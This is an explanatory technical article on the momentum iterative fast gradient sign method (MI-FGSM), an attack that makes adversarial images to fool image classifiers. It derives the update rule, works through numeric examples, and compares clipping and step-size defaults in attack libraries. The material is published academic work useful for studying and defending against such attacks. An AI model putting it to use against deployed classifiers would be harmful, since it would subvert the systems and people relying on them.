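# Momentum Iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM) and its bounded perturbation as a base for adversarial attacks

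## Gradient attacks with a limit on the change

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) makes adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced it for image classifiers in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* and used it to win both attack tracks of a competition at that year's NIPS conference. It is now used mostly as a base for other attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred attacks, sorted them into six classes, and used MI-FGSM as the default loop for four of the six.

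The method uses the gradient of the classifier's error measure, which is a list with one number for each pixel value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the error measure rises as that pixel value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can also compute this one, using about as much computation as one extra pass through the network.

### The constrained problem

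To a classifier, a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels is a list of 268,203 numbers, one for each of the three colour channels at each pixel. In the usual format each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Call the list *x* and the correct label *y*. The loss *J*(*x*, *y*) is the error measure, most often the cross-entropy, which equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to *y*. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it:

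$$\max_{x^*} \; J(x^*, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The L∞ norm in the constraint is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, and ε is the limit on that change. Dong and colleagues set ε to 16 in their main experiments, which is still the common choice. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write it as 16/255, or about 0.063. Under this limit, a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum. Every pixel value in the image may change by the full ε at the same time.

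Some attacks instead limit the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 limit allows a few pixel values to change a lot if the rest barely change, which an L∞ limit forbids. The two norms can differ greatly for the same change. If all *N* pixel values change by 16, the L∞ norm is 16 and the L2 norm is 16√*N*, or roughly 8,300 for the photograph above.

Neither norm measures what a person would notice. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε at 16 or below in most of their work because people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) also used the L∞ limit, but called for fuller measures of perceptual similarity. They pointed out that if pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who may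 change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly except by luck.

### Why the step uses only the sign

The loss of a deep network has no simple formula that an attacker could maximise directly. Close to the current image, though, a linear approximation may serve. Write *g* for the gradient at *x* and δ for a small change to the image:

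$$J(x + \delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i$$

Suppose that one step may change no pixel value by more than α. This limit applies to each pixel value separately, and each term of the sum contains only one of them, so the attacker can settle every $\delta_i$ without regard to the others. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\alpha$. Where it is negative, the best choice is $-\alpha$. The term contributes $\alpha |g_i|$ in both cases. (Where $g_i$ is zero the choice makes no difference, and the sign function returns zero.) The best step and its predicted gain are therefore

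$$\delta = \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i = \alpha \sum_i |g_i| = \alpha \, \|g\|_1$$

where $\|g\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches the same result through Hölder's inequality, which caps the sum at $\|g\|_1 \|\delta\|_\infty$. The sign step attains the cap.

Suppose the gradient for three pixel values is (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) and α is 1. The sign step is (1, −1, 1), with a predicted gain of 0.62. A step along the gradient, scaled until its largest entry is 1, is (1, −0.2, 0.04), with a predicted gain of about 0.52. The second step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, which the sign discards, but its predicted gain is smaller because it changes the second and third pixel values by much less than the limit allows.

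The sign therefore comes from the choice of norm. Under an L2 limit, the same reasoning gives the gradient divided by its L2 norm, and the predicted gain is α times that norm. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) gives a short proof of the general rule that this gain equals the size of the limit times the dual norm of the gradient. L1 is the dual of L∞, and L2 is its own dual.

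*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the sign step, starting from a linear model. If the model has *n* weights of average magnitude *m*, a sign step of size ε shifts its output by ε*mn*. This shift grows with the number of inputs while the L∞ norm of the change stays at ε, so many small changes can add up to a large effect. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the sign step is the exact worst case within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%.

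For deep networks, the sign step is optimal only for the linear approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave linearly enough for the step to work anyway, and that this near-linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples. The evidence on the second claim conflicts. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where a network's output changes slope along a line between two images. It found that an original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions, with more changes of slope along the sign-step direction than along random ones, and it treats the linear explanation as falsified. But *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that first-order predictions closely match its experiments. Both findings could hold, because a function with many slight bends can still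 be close to linear. An attacker doesn't need to settle the cause, but does need the gradient to remain a good guide over the whole step, which favours short steps.

### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues spends the whole perturbation limit in one step:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attack needs only one gradient computation. Kurakin and colleagues tested it against Inception v3, a standard image classifier, on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Even at the smallest limits, the attack halved the share of correct first guesses, but raising ε from there to 32 lowered that share very little further. This is roughly what one would expect if the gradient at the original image does not predict the loss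 well many units away.

In the same paper they proposed the iterative version, I-FGSM, under the name "basic iterative method". It takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

$$x^*_0 = x, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x^*_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\big) \Big\}$$

Clip keeps every pixel value within the range that ε and the image format allow. Because the gradient is recomputed at each step, a pixel value that rises in the first step may fall in the third. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step and ran 20 steps at ε = 16. Dong and colleagues set the step size to α = ε/*T*, where *T* is the number of iterations, so ten steps of 1.6 can change a pixel value by at most 16. I-FGSM needs *T* gradient computations instead of the one FGSM needs. In the Inception v3 test, for limits below 48, I-FGSM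 produced finer perturbations and more errors than FGSM.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues used it, keeps this update and changes the starting point:

$$x^*_0 = x + u, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big( x^*_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\big) \Big)$$

The start *u* is a random change within the limit. The projection Π moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it, which for an L∞ limit is the same as clipping. The steps in the experiments also add up to more than the limit allows. On handwritten digits, 40 steps of 0.01 with ε at 0.3 could produce a total change of 0.4, so the projection was needed to keep the change within the limit.

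The literature uses the name projected gradient descent (PGD) loosely. Textbook projected gradient methods move along the gradient itself, whereas the update above moves along its sign. In *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2024) calls the version that follows the gradient proximal gradient ascent, objects that this literature wrongly calls it projected gradient descent, and notes that practitioners prefer to take several FGSM steps instead. Papers also differ on whether PGD must include a random start. Below, PGD means I-FGSM with a random start and clipping to the limit.

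For each of five images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points to explore the loss around the image. The final losses were very similar, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima. However, the maxima were far apart, with angles near 90° between the perturbations. Many quite different changes to an image therefore seem to damage the network that supplied the gradients about equally. If so, the loss on that network gives an attacker little help in choosing a change that would also damage a different network.

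### Access, aims and the measure of success

All of these formulas require the network's gradients, and computing those requires its parameters. An attack with this access to its target is called white-box, and one without it is called black-box. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) considers white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems because their owners guard the parameters closely. This argument is weaker for models whose developers have published the parameters. A black-box attacker may be able to query the model and learn from its replies, but the owner can limit the number of queries.

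An attacker can get round both obstacles by making adversarial examples on another model, the surrogate, whose gradients are available, and submitting them to the intended target, the victim. An example transfers if it also fools the victim. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes such attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and finds that neither the surrogate nor the victim has to be a neural network. An attacker who uses MI-FGSM in this way has white-box access to the surrogate but not to the victim.

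The formulas above are all for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must make it output a particular label $y^*$. It lowers the loss for that label by replacing *y* with $y^*$ and subtracting the sign step instead of adding it. The difference between the two kinds of attack is considerable on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Kurakin and colleagues observed that an untargeted attack may only make the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another, so they also targeted the class that the network rated least likely, which could make it label a dog as an aeroplane.

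Here, an "adversarial image" is any image that the attack outputs, even if it fools no model. The success rate of an untargeted attack is the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies. For a targeted attack, it is the share to which the victim gives the chosen label. The untargeted measure also counts images that the victim would have misclassified without the attack. Dong and colleagues avoided this by choosing 1,000 images that all the models in their study classified correctly.

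Some papers instead report a transfer rate, which *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines as the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. If 600 of 1,000 adversarial images fool the surrogate, and the victim misclassifies 300 of those 600 and 50 of the other 400, the transfer rate is 300/600, or 50%, and the success rate is 350/1,000, or 35%. An attack that often fails on its own surrogate can still have a high transfer rate, because the calculation excludes those failures.

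### Too loose a fit, or too close

The same paper found that one-step examples transferred better than iterative ones between closely related networks. FGSM fooled its own surrogate least often but had the highest transfer rate, while the iterative attack aimed at the least likely class almost always fooled its surrogate and transferred worst. I-FGSM fell in between, though its gap to FGSM narrowed considerably when all images were counted. Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterative methods may overfit to the parameters of one network.

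Dong and colleagues built their method on that suggestion. They argue that FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it relies on a linear approximation over a distance at which the approximation may not hold, which makes the attack weak. I-FGSM greedily follows the current gradient at each step, so it easily ends in a poor local maximum, where the loss is high because of some peculiarity of the surrogate. The example then "overfits" the surrogate and stops working on other models. These terms come from an analogy with training, in which the image corresponds to the model being trained, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data.

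An attacker without access to the victim model wants the strength of a multi-step attack without overfitting to one network. MI-FGSM keeps the I-FGSM loop but sets each step using the sign of a running sum of current and past gradients, rather than the sign of the current gradient alone.

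## How the momentum term sets each step

Algorithm 1 of Dong and colleagues starts from the unchanged image and an empty sum. The perturbation limit ε and the number of iterations *T* fix the step size:

$$x^*_0 = x, \qquad g_0 = 0, \qquad \alpha = \varepsilon / T$$

The algorithm then repeats the following calculations, for *t* = 0 to *T* − 1:

$$d_t = \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y), \qquad \hat{g}_t = d_t \, / \, \|d_t\|_1$$

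$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \hat{g}_t$$

$$x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Here *d* is the current gradient, $\hat{g}$ is the same gradient after normalisation, and *g* is the accumulated gradient. Each has one number per pixel value. The attacker chooses the decay factor μ, which sets how much of *g* carries over to the next iteration.

### One pass through the loop

In each iteration, the attacker first computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the current image, as in I-FGSM. The attacker then divides this gradient by its L1 norm, so that the absolute values of its entries sum to 1. The entries keep their signs and relative sizes. To apply momentum, the attacker multiplies the old accumulated gradient by μ and adds the normalised gradient to it.

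Finally, each pixel value moves by α in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the new sum. The size of the entry does not affect the size of the move, so entries of 0.6 and 0.001 both raise their pixel values by α. A pixel value stays the same only if its entry is exactly zero.

After *T* iterations the algorithm returns the last image, which lies within the limit because *T* steps of ε/*T* cannot add up to more than ε. It keeps taking steps to raise the loss even after the surrogate first misclassifies the image. Like I-FGSM, it needs *T* gradient computations. Beyond that, it needs only memory for *g*, which is as large as the image, and a little more arithmetic.

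Because $g_0$ is zero, the first step is the same as in I-FGSM, and with *T* = 1 the method is FGSM. From the second step on, the old sum can outweigh the current gradient. A pixel value reverses direction only if its entry in the new normalised gradient has the opposite sign to its entry in the old sum and is more than μ times as large.

### Polyak's heavy ball

Dong and colleagues credit the idea of momentum to Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*. Polyak's rule for minimising a function *f*, now called the heavy-ball method, is

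$$x_{k+1} = x_k - a \nabla f(x_k) + \beta \, (x_k - x_{k-1})$$

The first two terms are ordinary gradient descent with step size *a*. The last term repeats a fraction β of the previous move. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation, explains the name by describing a point with inertia in a ravine. Gradient descent bounces between the walls, while the heavy point builds up speed along the bottom.

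The rule contains no running sum, but one is implicit in it. Define *v* by

$$v_{k+1} = \beta \, v_k + \nabla f(x_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k - a \, v_{k+1}$$

The previous move $x_k - x_{k-1}$ then equals $-a v_k$. Substituting this into Polyak's rule gives $x_k - a(\nabla f(x_k) + \beta v_k)$, which equals $x_k - a v_{k+1}$. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) also proves the equivalence for varying step sizes, with β adjusted for the change in step size.

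This second form is easy to compare with MI-FGSM. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both methods. MI-FGSM adds its step, rather than subtracting it as Polyak's method does, because MI-FGSM raises the loss. It also normalises each gradient, takes the sign of the sum, and keeps the perturbation within ε.

Taking the sign removes the speed that momentum adds when successive gradients agree, which is one of the two benefits of the heavy-ball method that *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes. The other is that momentum damps oscillation when the gradients disagree. In the heavy-ball method, if the gradient never changed, *v* would grow towards 1/(1 − β) times the gradient, so with β = 0.9 the steps would become almost ten times as long. In MI-FGSM, momentum can change the direction of a step, but no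 pixel value can move by more than α per iteration, however long the gradients agree. MI-FGSM also has to store *g* separately, because its previous move contains only the signs of *g*, whereas the previous move in Polyak's rule contains all the information in *v*.

Polyak's heavy-ball method also doesn't guarantee that the attack will find a high loss. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* reports that parameters that make the method converge fast on quadratic functions can make it cycle forever on other smooth, strongly convex functions. The loss of a deep network is generally not even convex as a function of the pixel values.

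Based on the optimisation literature, Dong and colleagues expected that accumulating past gradients would steady the direction of the steps and carry the image past poor local maxima. For the steadying effect they cite *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013), which found that momentum, together with careful initialisation, was crucial for training deep networks by stochastic gradient descent. The comparison is fairly loose. In stochastic training, successive gradients differ partly because each comes from a different random batch of examples, and summing them cancels some of the randomness. MI-FGSM computes every gradient on the same surrogate, starting from the same image. If the surrogate has no randomness of its own, the gradient changes only because the image has moved, so the sum smooths out variation along the path.

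### Why the sum needs normalised gradients

MI-FGSM adds gradients from different iterations, so without normalisation a gradient ten times as large would count ten times as much. Dong and colleagues say they normalise because they noticed that the scale of the gradients varies between iterations. Normalisation would have no effect in I-FGSM, which uses only the signs of the current gradient, because dividing a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its signs.

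They do not explain the variation, but the cross-entropy loss suggests one cause. An early version of their paper, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*, writes the gradient as the surrogate's prediction error multiplied by the derivatives of its logits, which are the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. For a single surrogate, with logits $l_c$ and probabilities $p_c$,

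$$\nabla_x J = \sum_c \big(p_c - 1[c = y]\big) \, \nabla_x l_c$$

where 1[*c* = *y*] is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. If the surrogate gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the error for that label is only 0.001 in absolute value, and the errors for all the other labels together add up to another 0.001. Once the attack has pushed the probability down to 0.5, the error for the correct label is 0.5, or 500 times as large. The derivatives of the logits change too, so the gradient need not grow by exactly that factor. Still, without normalisation, the later gradients could easily swamp the earlier ones. In a targeted attack the imbalance would tend to run the other way, because the error for the chosen label starts near 1 and shrinks as the attack succeeds.

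Normalisation gives every gradient the same total weight when it enters the sum, so a very small gradient counts as much as a large one even if much of it is rounding error. A gradient of exactly zero would make the division undefined.

Some code, such as Torchattacks, a library of attacks for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, divides the gradient by its mean absolute value instead of its L1 norm. The mean absolute value is the L1 norm divided by the number of pixel values *N*, so each normalised gradient is *N* times as large. The accumulated gradient starts at zero and is a weighted sum of these normalised gradients, so it is also *N* times as large at every iteration. Its signs do not change, so the steps are the same. For a 299-by-299-pixel colour photograph, the average absolute entry of a normalised gradient becomes 1 instead of about 0.0000037, which is easier to handle in low-precision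 arithmetic. Torchattacks computes the mean separately for each image in a batch, so one image's gradients cannot affect the weights in another's sum.

Dong and colleagues add that any other distance measure would also work for the normalisation. That may be true of the attack's effectiveness, but a different norm can change the steps. The L1 norm is always *N* times the mean absolute value, while the ratio between the L1 and L2 norms depends on how evenly a gradient is spread over the pixel values. Switching to the L2 norm would therefore change how much each iteration counts in the sum.

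### A worked example with three pixel values

Suppose an image has only three pixel values and the attacker sets ε = 8, *T* = 4 and μ = 1, so α = 2. The table lists the gradient at each iteration and the resulting steps.

| Iteration | Gradient | Gradient divided by its L1 norm | Accumulated gradient | MI-FGSM step | I-FGSM step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3, −1) | (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) | (2, 2, −2) | (2, 2, −2) |
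| 2 | (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3) | (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3) | (0.4, 0.8, −0.4) | (2, 2, −2) | (−2, 2, −2) |
| 3 | (4, −4, −2) | (0.4, −0.4, −0.2) | (0.8, 0.4, −0.6) | (2, 2, −2) | (2, −2, −2) |
| 4 | (−0.2, −0.3, 0.5) | (−0.2, −0.3, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.1, −0.1) | (2, 2, −2) | (−2, −2, 2) |
| Total change | | | | (8, 8, −8) | (0, 0, −4) |

The example gives both methods the same fixed gradients to isolate the effect of the accumulator. In a real attack, the two methods would compute gradients at different images from the third iteration on, because their second steps differ.

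For the first pixel value, the sign of the gradient alternates. I-FGSM raises the value by 2, lowers it by 2, and repeats, so the value ends where it began. The positive gradients are larger than the negative ones, even after normalisation. The accumulated gradient therefore never falls below 0.4, and MI-FGSM raises the value at every step until the total change reaches the limit of 8.

The change in the second pixel value depends on the normalisation. The L1 norms of the four gradients are 10, 1, 10 and 1, so in a sum of raw gradients the first and third would count ten times as much as the others. The raw sums for this pixel value are 3, 3.5, −0.5 and −0.8, so it would rise twice and fall twice, ending with no net change, and the whole perturbation would be (8, 0, −8).

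We can test the claim about other norms on the same numbers. Dividing by the L2 norm happens to give the same steps as in the table, but dividing each gradient by its largest absolute entry does not. In the second case, the last accumulated entry for the second pixel value becomes 0.5 + 1 − 1 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the pixel value's final step is downwards and it ends at 4.

At the fourth iteration, MI-FGSM moves every pixel value against the current gradient. Under the linear approximation, this step should lower the surrogate's loss by 2, whereas the I-FGSM step should raise it by 2. The sign of the current gradient gives the best single step under that approximation, so momentum reduces the predicted gain on the surrogate whenever it changes the sign of a nonzero entry. Momentum therefore has to be justified by the combined effect of several steps or by results on other models.

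With these gradients, MI-FGSM happens to end at the same perturbation as FGSM, since one step of size 8 along the signs of the first gradient also gives (8, 8, −8). If the fourth gradient were (−0.2, −0.5, 0.3), the accumulated entry for the second pixel value would fall from 0.4 to −0.1, so its last step would be downwards and MI-FGSM would end at (8, 4, −8). Later gradients can still reverse the direction of a pixel value's steps, but they need to outweigh the earlier ones.

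### The decay factor

Expanding the update of the accumulated gradient gives

$$g_{t+1} = \hat{g}_t + \mu \, \hat{g}_{t-1} + \mu^2 \hat{g}_{t-2} + \dots + \mu^t \hat{g}_0$$

With μ = 0, each step uses only the current gradient, as in I-FGSM. With μ between 0 and 1, older gradients count for less. In the last of ten iterations, the first gradient has a weight of about 0.39 if μ is 0.9, and about 0.002 if μ is 0.5. With μ = 1, the accumulated gradient is the unweighted sum of the normalised gradients.

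In the three-pixel example, lowering μ to 0.5 gives a total change of (8, 0, −4). The first pixel value still rises at every step, as it does with μ = 1, while the other two end at the same values as with I-FGSM. The decay factor therefore controls how strongly or how persistently new gradients must oppose the accumulated ones before a pixel value changes direction.

Dong and colleagues use μ = 1 in their main experiments, and transfer peaked near that value in their tests. The name "decay factor" is slightly misleading at this value, since nothing decays. The value is also outside the usual range for the heavy-ball method, whose coefficient *Towards Guided Descent* places strictly between 0 and 1. The *Lecture Notes* (2026), on convex optimisation, derive Polyak's heavy-ball rule from the motion of a body with friction proportional to its velocity. Dividing time into intervals of length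 *h* gives a coefficient of 1 − γ*h*, where γ is the strength of the friction. A coefficient of 1 means no friction, so the body would never lose speed on its own. In MI-FGSM, the fixed step size prevents speed from building up without limit, and the number of iterations is small.

A plain sum makes the direction harder to change as the attack goes on. The current gradient contributes half of the total weight at the second iteration, but only one tenth at the tenth. If the earlier gradients mostly had the same sign for a pixel value, the tenth is unlikely to reverse the direction of the step there. If their signs were mixed, the earlier entries have partly cancelled and the current gradient can still determine the direction.

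Dong and colleagues also tested values above 1, up to 2. At these values, older gradients count for more than recent ones. With μ = 2, the first gradient has 512 times the weight of the tenth, slightly more than the other nine combined. As μ grows without limit, the first gradient determines every step for each pixel value where it is not zero, and the total change approaches that of FGSM. Varying the decay factor thus gives a range of attacks from I-FGSM to FGSM.

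### Targeted attacks

The targeted version of MI-FGSM makes the same two changes as targeted I-FGSM. It uses the gradient of the loss for the chosen label $y^*$, and it subtracts the step:

$$d_t = \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y^*), \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The normalisation and the sum stay as they were.

Equation 11 in the published paper gives the full targeted sum but omits the gradient symbol from the numerator of the normalised gradient, leaving only $J(x^*_t, y^*)$. This must be a misprint. The loss is a single number, and cross-entropy is never negative, so adding it to every entry of the sum would make all the entries positive. The attack would then subtract α from every pixel value at every iteration, darkening the whole image evenly whatever label the attacker had chosen. The result is also described as an accumulated gradient in the sentence that introduces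 the equation, and the paper's untargeted formula includes the symbol.

For a targeted attack, Torchattacks multiplies the loss for the chosen label by −1 and then adds the step, as in an untargeted attack. Negating the loss negates every gradient without changing its norm, so the accumulated gradient is negated too, and adding its sign has the same effect as subtracting the sign of the original accumulated gradient.

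The attack that won the targeted track of the 2017 competition used yet another formula, which Dong and colleagues describe in their contribution to the contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). They divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its L1 norm. They then rounded each entry of the accumulated gradient to the nearest whole number, limited it to the range from −2 to 2, and multiplied it by α. Each step could therefore change a pixel value by 0, α or 2α in either direction, which they said gave a larger search space than the sign function.

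If the first gradient were (6, 3, −1), as above, dividing by the standard deviation would give roughly (2.1, 1.0, −0.3). The attack would lower the first pixel value by 2α and the second by α, and leave the third unchanged. The scale of the accumulated gradient does matter under this rule. Dividing by the L1 norm of a full-sized photograph's gradient would make nearly all the entries far smaller than 0.5, so they would round to zero and the image would hardly change.

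## How the perturbation stays within its limit

The signs of the accumulated gradient determine which way each pixel value moves, but they don't keep the total change within ε. Dong and colleagues note that an iterative attack can stay within this limit by clipping the image after each step or by setting the step size α to ε/*T*. Algorithm 1 uses the second method and has no clipping step. The code libraries discussed below all clip, and their default steps are larger than ε/*T*, which changes the attack more than one might expect.

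### Why *T* steps of ε/*T* are safe

Write $s_t$ for $\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$, the list of signs that sets the *t*-th step. The total change is the sum of the steps:

$$x^*_T - x = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

By the triangle inequality, the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Every entry of $s_t$ is 1, −1 or 0, so its L∞ norm is at most 1, and

$$\|x^*_T - x\|_\infty \;\le\; \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|s_t\|_\infty \;\le\; \alpha T = \varepsilon$$

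By the same argument, each pixel value has changed by at most *t*ε/*T* after *t* steps. In a ten-step attack, for example, the change after three steps is at most 0.3ε.

The proof holds for any surrogate, loss or momentum term, as long as the attack starts from the unchanged image and no step moves a pixel value by more than α. An attack that computes its gradients in some other way but keeps the sign step therefore has the same bound. PGD does not, because its random start may already move a pixel value by the full ε and its step size can be chosen freely. Tao and colleagues (2025) give these as the reasons why PGD has to clip. The winning entry in the targeted contest could change a pixel value by 2α in one iteration, so with α = ε/*T* it could have moved a value by 2ε in total. Its update rule needs either clipping or a step size half as large.

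Substituting ε/*T* for α gives a geometric picture of the result:

$$x^*_T - x = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon \, s_t$$

The limit keeps each pixel value's change between −ε and ε, so the permitted perturbations form a box. If no entry of the accumulated gradient is exactly zero, every entry of $\varepsilon s_t$ is either ε or −ε, so $\varepsilon s_t$ is a corner of the box. The perturbation is the average of *T* such corners, and an average of points in a box always lies in the box. FGSM moves to a single corner, while MI-FGSM ends at a corner only if all *T* steps point to the same one. In the earlier example with ε = 8 and *T* = 4, the perturbation (8, 4, −8) is the average of three copies of the corner (8, 8, −8) and one of (8, −8, −8).

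### Eleven possible changes

With Dong and colleagues' usual settings, ε = 16 and *T* = 10, each step is 1.6. A pixel value that takes *u* steps up and 10 − *u* steps down changes by

$$1.6\,u - 1.6\,(10 - u) = 3.2\,u - 16$$

*u* has only eleven possible values, so a pixel value can change only by a multiple of 3.2 between −16 and 16, inclusive. (A zero entry in the accumulated gradient would add values in between, but this is rare.) In general there are *T* + 1 possible changes, 2ε/*T* apart. If *T* is odd, zero is not among them, so every pixel value has to change.

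If one step is reversed, a pixel's value changes by 12.8 instead of 16. The difference is 3.2, twice the step size, because a step down replaces a step up. It is the same whichever step is reversed, since the final change depends on how many steps go up, not on their order.

An attack can easily leave much of its allowance unused. If a coin toss decided the direction of each step, only one pixel value in 512 would reach the limit, and the average absolute change would be about 3.9. Real gradients are not this random, but the calculation shows how two attacks with the same ε can produce perturbations of very different overall size. An attack will use more of its allowance if its accumulated gradient rarely changes sign.

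### Valid pixel values

Setting α = ε/*T* limits how far a pixel value moves from the original but does not keep it within the valid range. With ε = 16, a value of 250 that rises at every step would reach 266, above the maximum of 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. Algorithm 1, taken literally, can therefore output an invalid image. In their conference poster, Dong and colleagues apply a clipping function to the same update, and Tao and colleagues (2025) state MI-FGSM with both α = ε/*T* and clipping.

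Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, write out the clipping function. For one pixel value with original $x_i$ and current value $x^*_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{Clip}(x^*_i) = \min\{255,\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; x^*_i\}\}$$

The inner maximum raises a value that is too low, and the outer minimum lowers one that is too high. With ε = 16, an original value of 5 may end anywhere from 0 to 21. For originals from 16 to 239, the valid range has no effect, and if α is also ε/*T* then clipping never changes them. (The 2025 paper's version of the formula has a misprint: it puts the original value where the current one should be, so it would always return the original image.)

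Tao and colleagues (2023) identify this function as the projection to the nearest point in the part of the ε-box that contains only valid pixel values. Each pixel value has its own interval, independent of the others, so the attacker can find the nearest point one value at a time. Code often clips twice, first to within ε of the original value and then to the valid range. Both intervals contain the original value, so they always overlap and the order of clipping doesn't matter.

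Clipping after every step can give a different result from clipping only at the end. Suppose a pixel value starts at 250, rises for nine steps and falls on the tenth. With clipping after every step, it goes to 251.6, 253.2 and 254.8, stays at 255 for the next six steps, and finishes at 253.4. Without clipping, it would reach 264.4 and fall back to 262.8, and a single clip at the end would return it to 255. Clipping only at the end would also mean computing most of the gradients on images with pixel values that were absent from the surrogate's training data.

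### Larger steps with clipping

If the loop clips the perturbation to ε after every step, the limit holds for any step size α. By default, Torchattacks takes ten steps of 2/255 with ε at 8/255. Without clipping, a pixel value could move by up to 20/255, two and a half times the limit. With clipping, a value that always moves in one direction reaches the limit after four steps, and the clip cancels the other six.

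In this version, the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose that two of a pixel value's ten steps go down and eight go up. If the downward steps come first, the value falls by 4/255, then climbs to the upper limit and stays there. If they come last, it reaches the limit and then drops to 4/255 above the original. With the original rule, α would be 0.8/255 and the value would end 4.8/255 above its starting point in both cases. With larger steps and clipping, a pixel value can still reach the limit after early steps away from it, but the last few steps have more influence.

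When the step size α is 2ε or more, every step moves each pixel value to one end of its permitted range. The attack's output then depends only on the signs of the last accumulated gradient. Earlier steps affect those signs only through their contribution to the accumulated gradient and through the images at which the attacker computes later gradients.

Clipping alters the image but not the accumulated gradient. This separates MI-FGSM from the textbook method more clearly than the unconstrained formulas suggest. For a problem with constraints, the 2023 paper by Tao and colleagues gives Polyak's heavy-ball step as

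$$x^*_{t+1} = P\big[\, x^*_t + \alpha_t \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y) + \mu\,(x^*_t - x^*_{t-1}) \,\big]$$

where *P* is the projection. Momentum here comes from the previous move. If a pixel value has been stuck at its limit for an iteration, its previous move is zero, so it has no momentum and the first opposing gradient will move it away. In clipped MI-FGSM, the sum keeps growing while the gradients push against the limit. With μ = 1 and equal normalised gradients, a pixel value that has received six upward gradients would need more than six downward ones before it moved down, and a ten-step attack has only four left.

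### What the libraries do by default

Published versions of MI-FGSM differ a good deal in how far they could move a pixel value if nothing clipped it. The table lists this maximum distance, α*T*, as "travel". ARES is a library from the machine-learning group at Tsinghua University, where Dong and most of his co-authors worked. CleverHans' *attacks module* and MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method* (2019) document two other general-purpose versions. *attack.py* is research code for an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, with optional momentum.

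| Code | ε | α | *T* | Travel | Travel divided by ε | Steps needed to reach ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 16/255 | 1.6/255 | 10 | 16/255 | 1 | 10 |
| *attack.py* | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 20/255 | 1.25 | 16 |
| MindSpore | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3 |
| CleverHans | 0.3 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| Torchattacks | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 20/255 | 2.5 | 4 |
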